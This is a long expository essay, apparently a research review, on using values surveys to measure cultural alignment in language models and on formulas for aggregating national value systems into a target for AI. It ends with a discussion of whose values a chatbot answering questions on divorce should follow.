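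Leaving out the questions that models refuse lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.607 to 0.581 and hardly changed Claude Opus 4.7's. It may also hide some of the differences between groups, if people disagree especially strongly on those questions. In the multilingual study, 6.5 percent of answers were unusable. The question about pride in being a citizen of one's country had the most unusable answers, followed by the one on abortion.

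Models may also have been trained on the survey results. The World Values Survey's questions and tables are widely available online, as are articles about testing models with it. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly for this reason, but this only reduces the problem, because many publications reproduce the survey's 21 portraits.

Memorization matters most when the prompt names a country, since the model may then repeat a published figure. It is less likely to explain answers to prompts that name no country. Newer models also have trouble with change over time, which suggests that they are not simply repeating published figures, because the results of earlier waves are just as public as the latest ones.

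### Human questions put to a machine

Some survey questions make little sense for a computer program. When asked how important leisure time is in its life, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", in one case explaining that an artificial intelligence doesn't need leisure. Because of such switches, most of the analysis in *LLMs and Cultural Values* uses only prompts that asked for a human perspective.

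This could affect the European study, which did not prompt models to take a human perspective. Models rated how much the person in each portrait was "like you", and a model may say that someone who wants to be rich is not like it at all because it has no use for money. That answer would lower its alignment score without showing what it thinks people should value, and this may be partly why so many models scored below 0.67.

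*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) reports how Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1 answered the 40-portrait version of the Schwartz questionnaire. All three gave the highest ratings to benevolence and universalism, and benevolence also comes first in the common human order. DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower than the other two, which Segerer links to collectivist culture in China. But DeepSeek's explanations include statements that, as an AI, it has no personal goals or ambitions. Its low ratings may therefore reflect how it describes chatbots rather than which values it would recommend to people. The comparison is also very uncertain because it covers only three models and 40 items.

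Models' answers also change when researchers paraphrase a question or force the model to use a fixed scale, according to one earlier study described in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. Another found larger models fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, but less so on controversial topics. The European study used one wording for each question, so its 20 repetitions measure how stable the answers to that wording are, but not whether a different wording would produce the same answers.

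### Whether survey answers predict advice

Users are more likely to ask a chatbot whether they should leave their husband than to ask it to rate divorce from 1 to 10. Survey scores are therefore useful to them only if a model's ratings are related to the advice it gives.

Economists have a similar problem when they ask people how much they would pay for cleaner air, because stated amounts may differ from real payments. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies economists' tests for this problem to language models. Repeating a question is an easy way to check whether a model gives the same answer again, but it can't show whether that answer matches what the model does when it acts.

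In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight models whose internal probabilities researchers can access. They used 104 real requests from chatbot users, Reddit and an advice column, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in a value questionnaire and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing benevolence, for example, if people who cared more about benevolence tended to identify with it.

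Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply. They averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for each of the ten Schwartz values to rank the values that the model tends to express in its replies. They then compared this ranking with the one from the model's questionnaire answers using rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

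| Rankings compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 40-portrait and 21-portrait questionnaires | 0.74 |
| Replies and 40-portrait questionnaire | 0.31 |
| Replies and 21-portrait questionnaire | 0.28 |

The two questionnaires agree fairly well with each other, but neither predicts the models' replies well. The correlation between questionnaire results and replies varies widely between models. For the 40-portrait version, it is 0.72 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model and slightly negative for one of the Qwen 3 models. In all eight models, power ranks higher in the replies than in the questionnaire, and hedonism ranks lower.

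People's questionnaire answers, by contrast, did help predict which replies they identified with. A mismatch between the questionnaire and the replies therefore does not fully explain the weak relationship found in the models.

Song and colleagues think the questionnaires are too transparent. A portrait of someone who wants to be rich makes it obvious which value the question is about, so a model can give the socially desirable answer. When they rewrote the portraits to make the values less obvious, the models' answers to questions about the same value became less consistent.

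The researchers also told the models to answer as people from particular demographic groups. The models' questionnaire answers then differed between groups in much the same way as real people's do, but the probabilities of the replies did not. If the same is true of nationality, a model could fill in a questionnaire convincingly as a Bulgarian and still give Bulgarians the same advice as everyone else.

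The experiment measures only how likely a model is to give one of five prepared replies, not what it would write freely, although the best of the five was usually about as likely as replies the model wrote itself. None of the eight models is among the ten in the European study, and newer commercial models may be more consistent. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) also gives reason for doubt. It asks models in how many of 100 situations they would act in a certain way, and describes what they say about themselves as generic.

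Tao and colleagues cautioned against generalising from a model's survey answers to its other uses. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria could be larger or smaller in real conversations. Researchers could test this by asking people in both countries to rate the same pieces of advice, as the 681 raters did, and checking which country's preferred replies the models are more likely to give.

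## Combining national value systems into a target for AI

A company whose chatbot serves both Swedes and Bulgarians could try to give it a single set of values as close as possible to those of both populations. This is one approach to pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI for people whose values differ. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa et al., 2022) presents a method for computing such a set and applies it to EVS data from 34 countries. Two of the method's settings determine whether the combined values put religion first and whether they accept or reject same-sex parents, even when the survey answers stay the same.

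### Judgements, weights and distance

A value system in this method consists of judgements and weights. A judgement measures, from −1 to 1, how far an action harms or promotes a value. The method includes judgements because people can share a value but apply it differently. At a funeral, for example, Western mourners show respect by wearing black, while mourners in many Asian cultures favour white. A weight measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly someone prefers one value to another, with 0.5 meaning indifference.

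The consensus value system is the one that disagrees least with the members' own. For a single judgement or weight, let x be a member's number, w the member's influence and c the consensus. The method chooses the c that minimises

(w₁|x₁ − c|ᵖ + w₂|x₂ − c|ᵖ + … + wₙ|xₙ − c|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The exponent p determines how much large disagreements count compared with small ones. Suppose five countries with equal influence give religiosity weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9.

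| p | Consensus | Average disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| infinity | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

With p = 1, the method minimises the sum of disagreements, and the consensus is the median. Moving it up from 0.3 would bring it closer to two countries but further from three. With p = 2, a disagreement of 0.6 counts 36 times as much as one of 0.1, and the consensus is the mean, weighted by influence. As p grows, the largest disagreement outweighs all the others. At infinity, only the largest counts, so the consensus is halfway between the lowest and highest numbers.

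Lera-Leri and colleagues call p an "ethical principle". They describe p = 1 as utilitarian, after Jeremy Bentham, because it serves the total and therefore the majority, and p = infinity as egalitarian, after John Rawls, because it serves the worst-off member. Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024), in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, illustrate the difference with a city choosing between a car park and a bike lane. If most residents drive, the utilitarian principle favours the car park, while the egalitarian principle favours the bike lane because cyclists are the worst-off group. They add that most values of p between 1 and infinity are hard to interpret.

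These labels are misleading because the formula measures disagreement, not welfare. The country furthest from the consensus may not be badly off in any other way. High values of p also reward exaggeration. If the country at 0.9 claimed a weight of 1.0, the egalitarian consensus would rise from 0.55 to 0.60 and the mean from 0.42 to 0.44, but the median would stay at 0.30.

### Three survey questions

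The European example uses two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions. Lera-Leri and colleagues set each country's weight on religiosity to the share of its respondents who call religion important in their lives, and its weight on permissiveness to the remaining share.

The judgements come from two other questions: whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, on a five-point scale, and whether divorce is justifiable, on the ten-point scale. Lera-Leri and colleagues converted both scales to run from −1 to 1. In each country, the average answer of religious people became the judgement under religiosity, and everyone else's average became the judgement under permissiveness. These are the figures for eight of the countries.

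| Country | Weight on religiosity | Same-sex parents: religious | Same-sex parents: non-religious | Divorce: religious | Divorce: non-religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 0.94 | −0.71 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Poland | 0.80 | −0.49 | −0.20 | −0.17 | 0.34 |
| Russia | 0.51 | −0.59 | −0.56 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Lithuania | 0.48 | −0.56 | −0.50 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Germany | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
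| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Estonia | 0.26 | −0.52 | −0.23 | −0.07 | 0.24 |
| Czechia | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The 2022 paper describes the first action as adoption by homosexual couples, although the survey question doesn't mention adoption. The paper stresses that the example only illustrates the method and is not meant as a realistic account of European values.

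### One survey, several consensuses

Lera-Leri and colleagues computed the consensus twice, once weighting all countries equally and once weighting them by population. A longer journal version, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), added results for p = 2 and p = 3. The table gives the 2024 figures.

| Influence | p | Weight on religiosity | Same-sex parents, under religiosity | Same-sex parents, under permissiveness |
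|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.288 | −0.054 |
| Equal | 2 | 0.535 | −0.224 | −0.032 |
| Equal | 3 | 0.548 | −0.200 | −0.029 |
| By population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 |
| By population | 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.059 |
| By population | 3 | 0.521 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| Either | infinity | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.077 |

When countries have equal influence, religiosity ranks above permissiveness at every p. When influence is weighted by population and p = 1, permissiveness ranks higher, because Germany, France and Great Britain have large populations that lean towards permissiveness. Both judgements of same-sex parents also change from negative to positive, although 0.007 is practically neutral. Judgements of divorce are positive in every row.

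An AI system would still have to turn these numbers into a verdict on the action. The simplest way is to multiply each judgement by its weight and add the results. With equal influence and p = 1, the verdict on same-sex parents is

0.504 × (−0.288) + 0.496 × (−0.054) = −0.17.

When countries are weighted by population, the combined score on same-sex parents is 0.11 at p = 1, −0.03 at p = 2, −0.07 at p = 3 and −0.12 at p = ∞. Only one of the seven combinations in the table yields a system that accepts same-sex parents.

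### How far the data determine the results

The finding that Europe slightly prefers religiosity at p = 1 (0.504) is an accident of the computation. Seventeen countries have a weight of 0.48 or less and seventeen have 0.51 or more, so every weight from Lithuania's 0.48 to Russia's 0.51 gives the same total disagreement. The program could equally well have returned 0.49, which would mean a slight preference for permissiveness.

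The egalitarian weight of 0.580 is unique, but only two countries determine it. It is the midpoint between Czechia (0.22) and Georgia (0.94), and the other 32 countries could have any weights between those two without changing it. Without Georgia, the most religious country would have been Montenegro (0.87), and the consensus would have fallen to 0.545. An egalitarian consensus is therefore sensitive to which countries join a survey wave.

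In the 2022 formula, population also makes no difference when p is infinite, because the influence w is not raised to the power p and so matters less as p grows. Salas-Molina and colleagues raise w to the power p as well, so population still matters. With populations of about 84 million for Germany and 38 million for Poland, those two countries would determine the result in their version, and the weight on religiosity would be about 0.50. Two formulas with the same ethical label can therefore differ in whether they count a small country as much as a large one.

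The egalitarian judgements are even less certain. At infinity, the method minimises the largest disagreement across all the judgements. That disagreement is over same-sex parents under permissiveness, where Azerbaijan is at −0.85 and Iceland at 0.70, so the consensus has to be about −0.08. The other three judgements can then vary within limits without increasing the largest disagreement. For divorce under permissiveness, any value from just below 0 to about 0.32 is equally good, which probably explains why the 2022 paper reports 0.234 and the 2024 version 0.159.

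### Whether the numbers measure values

People who don't call religion important are not necessarily permissive. In 18 of the 34 countries, these non-religious people on average reject the statement that same-sex couples are as good parents as others. In Azerbaijan, they reject it slightly more firmly than religious people do (−0.85 versus −0.83). Estonia has one of the highest weights on permissiveness, at 0.74, yet its non-religious people average −0.23 on the statement, while religious Swedes average 0.44. The label "permissive" describes non-religious people fairly well in Western Europe but badly in much of the East.

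The weights also measure how many people call a value important, not how strongly they prefer it to others. A weight of 0.75 is supposed to mean that a member clearly prefers one value to another, but here it means that 75 percent of people called religion important, in a question that let them call everything else important too. A country where everyone cares moderately about religion would get a weight of 1, and one where half the people are fervent believers would get 0.5.

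Treating each country as one member hides the variation inside countries, which is larger than the variation between them on all these subjects. It also changes the effect of p. When each country's influence is proportional to its population and p = 2, the consensus weight of 0.495 is the share of all people in the 34 countries who call religion important. If each person were a separate member with a weight of either 0 or 1, the consensus would still be 0.495 at p = 2. But at p = 1 it would drop to 0, because slightly more than half of people would have a weight of 0. At p = infinity it would be 0.5, whatever the shares were.

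For the judgements, Lera-Leri and colleagues also needed to know how people rate not performing an action, which the EVS doesn't ask. In 2022 they assumed this rating was the exact negative of the rating for performing it. Non-religious Swedes rate divorce at 0.76, so by this assumption they rate not divorcing at −0.76, as if staying married violated their values. But people who accept divorce mostly think couples should be free to choose. The assumption doesn't affect the figures for divorce itself, and the 2024 version dropped it. That version also renamed "adoption" to "parenthood", which is closer to the survey question.

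Finally, the questions about the two actions use different scales. A converted score of 0 means "neither agree nor disagree" on one question and 5.5 out of 10 on the other. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that combined scores depend on the units of their inputs. The finding that religious Poles rate divorce lower than non-religious Poles do is therefore safer than the finding that religious Poles rate divorce higher than same-sex parenthood.

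### What happens with 795 individuals

The 2024 version also tests the method on individuals. In 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents to divide 100 points among six options for its energy policy and to explain their choices. The options included leaving decisions to the market and letting residents generate their own energy. Researchers had used the points and explanations to estimate how each of 795 residents ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. They had also estimated which values each resident considered relevant to each option.

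The consensus ranking became less informative as p increased. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness had an average rank of 2.14 and nature 2.53, and the other three values tied at about 2.9. At p = infinity, all five tied at exactly 3, because in a group this large some people rank a given value first and others rank it last, and the midpoint of those ranks is 3.

Neither extreme of p produced a useful consensus on the links between values and options. Each link was 1 if a resident considered the value relevant to the option and 0 if not. No link had majority support, so at p = 1 the consensus was 0 for every link, as if no value mattered to any option. At p = infinity it was 0.5 for every link. Only p = 2 preserved the share of residents who made each link, such as the 45 percent who linked leadership to letting the municipality take charge.

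The same would happen with individual EVS answers. In almost every large sample, someone answers 1 to the question on divorce and someone else answers 10, so the egalitarian consensus would be 5.5 in Sweden, in Georgia and in Europe as a whole. The method gives a more interesting result for the 34 countries only because national averages have already removed the extreme answers.

### Choosing p

Any choice of p favours someone, so Lera-Leri and colleagues give decision-makers a procedure for choosing it. They plot how far the consensus at each p is from the two extremes and look for the transition point, where the two distances are equal. They call a consensus below that point utilitarian and one above it egalitarian. The transition point can differ between judgements and weights. In the 2022 results with each country's influence based on population, p = 2.5 was egalitarian for the judgements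 but slightly utilitarian for the weights. This is one reason to compute the two separately, so that a decision-maker can choose a different p for each.

The procedure also shows that p has no fixed ethical meaning. In the European example, the consensus is practically the same as the egalitarian one once p passes 6 for the weights and 7 for the judgements. In the Dutch case, p must reach 13 for the rankings and 15 for the links between values and options.

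Decision-makers should also compare what members gain and lose. For the 34 countries with equal influence, moving from p = 1 to infinity reduces the largest disagreement on the weight from 0.44 to 0.36 and raises the average disagreement only from 0.181 to 0.186, so accommodating Georgia leaves the other countries only slightly worse off on average. In the Dutch case, the same move halved the largest disagreement on the links but increased the average sevenfold.

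None of this settles which trade-off a decision-maker should accept. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) argues that choosing an aggregation method depends on values, much as choosing an ethical theory does, and that different methods may benefit different people. It therefore calls for openness about how the method was chosen. In the European example, a developer would have to publish at least p and each country's influence, because together they can reverse the result.

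### Guidelines for other methods

Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, recommend aggregating with p = 1 when members' value systems are similar and with a higher p when opinions are far apart, so that minorities keep some influence. They say that choosing p between the extremes carries no risk of bias. This is too optimistic, because p = 2 and p = 3 rank different values first when influence is set by population.

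Abia Alonso and colleagues use participatory budgets as one example, in which residents vote on how a city spends some of its money. Wealthier residents vote more often, so the researchers propose a moderately high p to compensate. But a higher p gives more influence to people with unusual values, whatever their income, so it won't help poorer residents if their values are fairly typical. Giving poorer residents a larger w would address the problem directly.

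Abia Alonso and colleagues give more useful advice on judgements. If people apply a value in opposite ways, the average judgement may be one that nobody holds. For example, some people think security requires gun control, and others think it requires owning a gun. They suggest splitting such a value in two, here into public and personal security, so that people disagree about how much weight each value should get rather than what the word means. Splitting might also help with the consensus on same-sex parents, where a judgement near 0 represents neither Iceland's view nor Azerbaijan's.

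*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) assumes that people make the same judgements about how far each option promotes each value, but give the values different weights. A program then infers the weights from people's choices. Assuming shared judgements makes aggregation easier, but the assumption suits traffic safety better than sexual morality. In the EVS data, countries differ in their judgements at least as much as in their weights.

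Abia Alonso and colleagues also propose that the consensus should produce decisions as close as possible to those the members' own value systems would produce, which they call minimal decision divergence. The usual method doesn't guarantee this because it compares numbers, not decisions. If each of the 34 countries combined its own weights and judgements, 14 would accept the statement about same-sex parents and 20 would reject it. A consensus that rejected it would match 20 countries' decisions, whether its score was −0.01 or −0.5. For an AI system that has to act, matching decisions is probably a better standard than numerical closeness, although it requires listing the decisions in advance.

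If people can meet, they could deliberate instead. A citizens' panel can draft a shared value system without a large survey, and its members can discover through discussion that they mean different things by the same word. However, the result may depend on who dominates the discussion, and a second panel might reach a different result.

### Several agreements instead of one

When opinions fall into camps, a single consensus may lie between them and suit none of them. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets members form groups, each with its own agreement. Each member has a limit on how much it will concede.

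The method starts by linking every pair of countries whose value systems differ by less than both countries' limits. In each round, every country moves part of the way towards the countries it is linked to and part of the way back to its original position. The method removes a link when two countries are too far apart and adds one when they come close enough. Countries that remain connected end up with the same value system.

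Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied this to the three EVS questions from the 2022 example, for what they describe as 36 countries. They gave every country the same limits, taken from the distances between pairs of countries.

| Limit | Groups | Average distance within groups: judgements | Average distance within groups: weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of pairs are closer | 11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
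| half of pairs are closer | 2 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| three quarters of pairs are closer | 1 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

With the middle limit, the countries divide roughly along the old line between East and West. One group, mainly Eastern European countries plus Italy and Portugal, leans towards religiosity. The other, mostly Western European, leans towards permissiveness. The two groups agree on the following judgements.

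| Group | Same-sex parents, under religiosity | Same-sex parents, under permissiveness | Divorce, under religiosity | Divorce, under permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards religiosity | −0.62 | −0.38 | −0.37 | 0.15 |
| Leans towards permissiveness | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

The paper assigns these rows the other way round and states that the more religious group rates both actions higher, which must be a mistake. In the 2022 figures for countries with a religious majority, religious people's rating of same-sex parents is highest in Portugal, at 0.11, and well below zero in nearly all the others, so the group's average can't be 0.11.

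The agreements also give some countries far more influence than others. The formula is meant to protect members from unwanted agreements, on the theory that they concede less on values they care about. It divides each country's disagreement by 1 minus the country's weight on that value, then squares the result. For judgements under religiosity, this multiplies Georgia's squared disagreement by 1/0.06², or 278, and Russia's by 1/0.49², or about 4. If the religious group consists of the 17 countries with a religious majority, Georgia alone has about half the influence on these judgements. The formula then gives −0.61 for same-sex parents, close to the published −0.62. An ordinary average would be −0.51, so the formula moves the agreement for the other 16 countries towards Georgia's position.

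Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that, even with only two groups, countries' value systems fit their group's agreement better than they fit the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. Some improvement was inevitable, since adding groups nearly always reduces the disagreement within each, and 36 groups of one country would have none. In the Dutch case, the tightest limit split 876 residents into 45 groups, many with only one member. Several agreements are also of little use when the same decision must apply to everyone, as with an EU rule.

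The limits are the least realistic part of the European example, because no country stated how far it would concede and the EVS doesn't ask people what they would accept from others. The procedure also compares linked countries' current positions with each other, not each country's final position with its starting point, so a country could in principle move past its limit in a series of small steps. Researchers could measure the limits instead of assuming them by asking respondents which rules they would accept despite disagreeing with them.

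## Whose values an AI system should follow when populations differ

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether divorce is wrong. In the EVS figures that Lera-Leri and colleagues used, acceptance of divorce averages about 8.6 out of 10 in Sweden, 5.2 in Poland and 3.3 in Georgia. A developer who knows these averages still has to decide whether the chatbot should answer the same way in all three countries, and what it should say.

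### Why popular views are not automatically right

Georgians on the whole disapprove of divorce, but concluding that a chatbot should tell them divorce is wrong requires another premise, that whatever a population believes is right. Hardly anyone accepts that premise, because it would mean that slavery was right wherever most people approved of it. It would also mean that divorce became less wrong in Australia as acceptance there rose.

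Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that developers can't work out what AI ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, since people can be mistaken. Letting a model learn from examples of good conduct doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose the examples and decide whether to include the behaviour of plainly unethical people.

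One reply is that a majority's view is at least evidence of what is right. If 1,001 people judge a moral question independently, and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. But if each person has a 45 percent chance of being right, the majority will almost always be wrong. People in the same country also don't judge independently, since they share schools, media and churches. A survey can't show which case applies, because it records what people think, not whether they are right.

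Another reply is that surveys can matter even if the majority is wrong. Gabriel notes that shared moral beliefs help communities settle conflicts and cooperate, so it may be prudent for AI to respect them even if they have no deeper foundation. People may also have a right to a say in rules that affect them. Both are good reasons to look at surveys, but they are moral principles about how to treat people's views, and a survey can't supply them.

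### Why disagreement does not rule out a right answer

The disagreement between Swedes and Georgians about divorce also doesn't mean that no view of it is right. People once disagreed about whether the Earth moves, and one side was right.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie had a better argument against moral truth. Scientists disagree because their evidence is incomplete, he argued, but moral disagreements seem to come from different ways of life. People approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. If people's way of life fully explains their moral beliefs, we don't need moral facts to explain them.

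Defenders of moral truth can reply that people may reach different moral judgments because their circumstances differ. Where women can't earn a living, divorce may leave a wife destitute, so two people in different countries who care equally about her welfare may judge divorce differently. Schwartz and Bardi found that people across countries rank broad values in a similar order, which fits this reply. Tracing a belief to upbringing also doesn't show that it is false, since upbringing also explains why most people believe that the Earth moves.

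Even if Mackie is right, it doesn't follow that a chatbot should accept every local view. "AI should not impose values on people" is also a moral claim, so it needs a defence like any other.

Gabriel thinks developers don't have to settle this dispute. They can only align AI with beliefs about value, whether or not they are true. Even someone who discovered the true moral theory probably couldn't convince everyone else through evidence and argument. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live, which the political philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. A developer who is unsure which moral theory is true could give each one a probability and weigh them accordingly, but other people would choose different probabilities. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair.

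This approach isn't neutral either, because it starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which rules out the view that wives must obey their husbands. A developer who adopts it has to defend it as a moral position.

### Building on human rights

Developers could start from principles already widely shared, and human rights are the leading candidate. People support them for different reasons. Some believe human life is sacred, while others see rights as a contract between citizens and the state or as a proven way to reduce harm. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. People accept the same principles for one area of life, each for reasons drawn from their own religion or philosophy, so nobody has to adopt anyone else's morality. According to Gabriel, scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, and international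 human rights have had some success in curbing state violence.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives men and women equal rights during marriage and when it ends. A chatbot that followed it would say that a wife has the same right to leave as her husband and that nobody has to put up with violence. It would not say whether divorce is wrong, because the declaration doesn't. The European Court of Human Rights even held in 1986 that the right to marry does not include a right to divorce. A Swede might find this answer evasive, and someone whose religious law makes divorce easier for husbands than for wives would object to the part about equality.

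Human rights give AI developers little guidance, partly because of a trade-off that Gabriel describes. Rights that forbid harm have wide support but leave many questions open. Rights to goods such as health care and education would give developers more guidance, but fewer people support them. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so developers have to work out what those rights require of a chatbot.

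A more serious problem is that people can agree on a word but not on its meaning. Gabriel cites Jobin and colleagues' comparison of 84 AI ethics documents. The documents converged on five principles, among them transparency, fairness and privacy, but differed substantially in how these principles were interpreted and whom they applied to. Gabriel asks whether such words are only "placeholders" that hide disagreement.

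Research on democracy suggests that the hidden disagreement can be large. Welzel and Kirsch (2017), in *Democracy Misunderstood*, analysed World Values Survey answers from about 75,000 people in 60 countries, collected between 2010 and 2014. Respondents rated how essential various features are to democracy, from 1 (not at all) to 10.

| Feature of democracy | Average rating | Answered 8 or higher | Answered 1 |
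|---|---|---|---|
| People choose their leaders in free elections | 7.9 | 67% | 3% |
| Women have the same rights as men | 7.8 | 65% | 4% |
| Civil rights protect people from state oppression | 7.4 | 56% | 4% |
| People obey their rulers | 6.0 | 37% | 12% |
| The army takes over when the government is incompetent | 4.4 | 21% | 28% |
| Religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws | 4.2 | 18% | 28% |

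Welzel and Kirsch average the last three ratings into an index of authoritarian notions of democracy. The index uses the same ten-point scale and runs from about 2.4 in Germany and Sweden to about 8.7 in Egypt and Pakistan. Differences between countries account for 25 percent of the variation in authoritarian notions but only 14 percent in liberal ones. More than a fifth of respondents scored fairly high on both. In Japan, people who considered the liberal features essential tended to reject the authoritarian ones, while in India such people tended to accept the authoritarian features too.

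Someone in Pakistan who praises democracy may therefore mean something quite different from a Swede who praises it. The abstract of the published version, *Democracy Misunderstood* (2018), is worded more cautiously than the working paper. It describes people's understanding of democracy as ambiguous, with authoritarian notions mixing with liberal ones and even overshadowing them.

Welzel and Kirsch argue that fear does not explain the answers. They found no significant link between state repression and authoritarian notions after controlling for education, access to information and emancipative values. They also found that more repressive countries did not have more missing answers, but this is weak evidence because frightened respondents may give a safe answer instead of refusing.

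An experiment with 6,150 people in the United States, Italy, Egypt, India, Thailand and Japan gives more reason for hope. In *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy*, Chu, Williamson and Yeung showed each person three pairs of imaginary countries and asked which country in each pair was more democratic. They randomly assigned nine features to each country so that they could measure each feature's effect separately.

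| Feature | Average increase in the chance of being chosen as more democratic |
|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, compared with none | 17 points |
| Strong protection of civil liberties, compared with none | 16 points |
| Equal rights for men and women, compared with very unequal rights | 14 points |
| Relative equality between rich and poor, compared with high inequality | 10 points |

Elections and civil liberties were among the three most important features in all six countries. Whether people obeyed the government hardly mattered, even in Egypt, where Welzel and Kirsch had found very strong authoritarian notions.

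Differences in method may explain much of the conflict, since people can rate both elections and obedience as essential but have to weigh them against each other when they choose between two countries. Chu and colleagues also didn't ask about military takeovers or religious authorities, so their results don't contradict the findings on those two items. They recruited people through the survey company Qualtrics, using quotas, and their Egyptian and Indian samples may include too few poor and less educated people.

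People may therefore really agree on the core of democracy, even if many of them add authoritarian ideas to it. Developers can best address the placeholder problem by testing agreement on specific cases. For example, asking whether a wife may leave without her husband's consent would reveal more than asking whether people support equality.

### Adapting to the country or the user

A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer still reflects somebody's values, and models' default answers are closest to those of people in north-western Europe. Adapting answers to each country would remove the advantage this gives north-western Europeans and would respect each society's right to govern itself. Gabriel finds it intuitively appealing to align AI with the principles of justice that a society endorses, as long as those principles have the right kind of support. Researchers can already adjust how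 strongly a model expresses a value, although *VALUEFLOW*, a study of ten models, found asymmetries in how well this works.

A chatbot adapted to each country's average views would tell a Swede that divorce is a private matter and a Georgian that it is usually wrong. In Poland, where the average is near the middle of the scale, it would call divorce a borderline case. But the fifth of Poles who don't call religion important average about 7.0, and the rest about 4.7. The national average describes neither group well, and people's views on such questions generally vary more within countries than between them.

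In Georgia, the adapted answer could do more harm. A woman thinking of leaving her husband would hear from the chatbot what she may already hear from her relatives. The chatbot would add to the majority's pressure on her when she may have turned to it for another opinion.

Gabriel also warns that some preferences concern how other people should live, including their sexuality, and that an AI system that automatically counted such preferences could restrict those people's freedom. He cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may come to accept less than they deserve. Wives who tell interviewers that a woman should stay with her husband whatever happens may say so partly because they never had a way to leave. Gabriel concludes that wide local support doesn't justify oppressive practices, so some limits on AI have to apply everywhere.

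Defenders of adaptation can reply that the chatbot should adapt to the user instead of the country. If a user says she is a practising Catholic and asks what her church teaches about divorce, the chatbot can explain the teaching in detail. This works well when users state their own perspective. The user's language is a poor substitute for such a statement, since a question in Russian may come from Moscow, Riga or Tel Aviv, and guessing someone's values from their language risks stereotyping them.

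Adapting to the user's values can also harm other people. If a husband believes his wife has no right to leave, the AI system would tell him he is right. Gabriel points out that people can want things that harm themselves, so a system that simply follows its user's values may also serve the user badly.

Tailoring a chatbot's factual information to the user's country is easier to defend than tailoring its moral judgments. A Georgian user asking about divorce, for example, needs to know Georgian law and where to find help locally. A chatbot can provide both without taking a position on whether divorce is wrong.

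### Agreeing on how to answer

People who disagree about divorce might still agree on how a chatbot should answer questions about it, and an overlapping consensus would need to cover only those answers. A devout Georgian could accept a chatbot because it explains her church's position fairly, and a secular Swede could accept the same chatbot because it leaves the decision to him.

Gabriel considers two ways to find such rules. One is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel suggests they would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, to remain under human control. They might also insist that it benefit the worst-off. Someone who could turn out to be the devout Georgian, the secular Swede or a wife in danger would presumably want accurate information about divorce, without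 a lecture from either side. But the choice is hypothetical, and another philosopher might imagine a different one.

The other way is to let people discuss and vote. Rules people have actually endorsed are more legitimate than rules they would supposedly endorse. But a vote may not produce a clear winner. Suppose three voters rank the possible answers as follows.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
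|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | "Divorce is wrong" | present several views | "Divorce is a private matter" |
| Ben | present several views | "Divorce is a private matter" | "Divorce is wrong" |
| Clara | "Divorce is a private matter" | "Divorce is wrong" | present several views |

Clara dislikes evasive answers even more than answers she disagrees with. Two of the three voters prefer "wrong" to several views, two prefer several views to "private", and two prefer "private" to "wrong". Whichever answer wins, a majority would prefer another one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that any rule that consistently ranks options from individual rankings violates at least one mild condition of reasonableness. Gabriel accepts that no perfect procedure exists, but thinks democratic discussion can still show which proposals work best.

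In work on pluralistic alignment, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguished three ways for a model to reflect different values. The table applies them to divorce.

| Approach | What the model does | How it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | presents several reasonable views in one response | explains religious and secular positions and the reasons for each |
| Steerable | answers from a requested perspective | explains the Catholic position to a user who asks for it |
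| Distributional | gives answers in the same proportions as a population | says that divorce is wrong in 30 percent of its replies if 30 percent of people think so |

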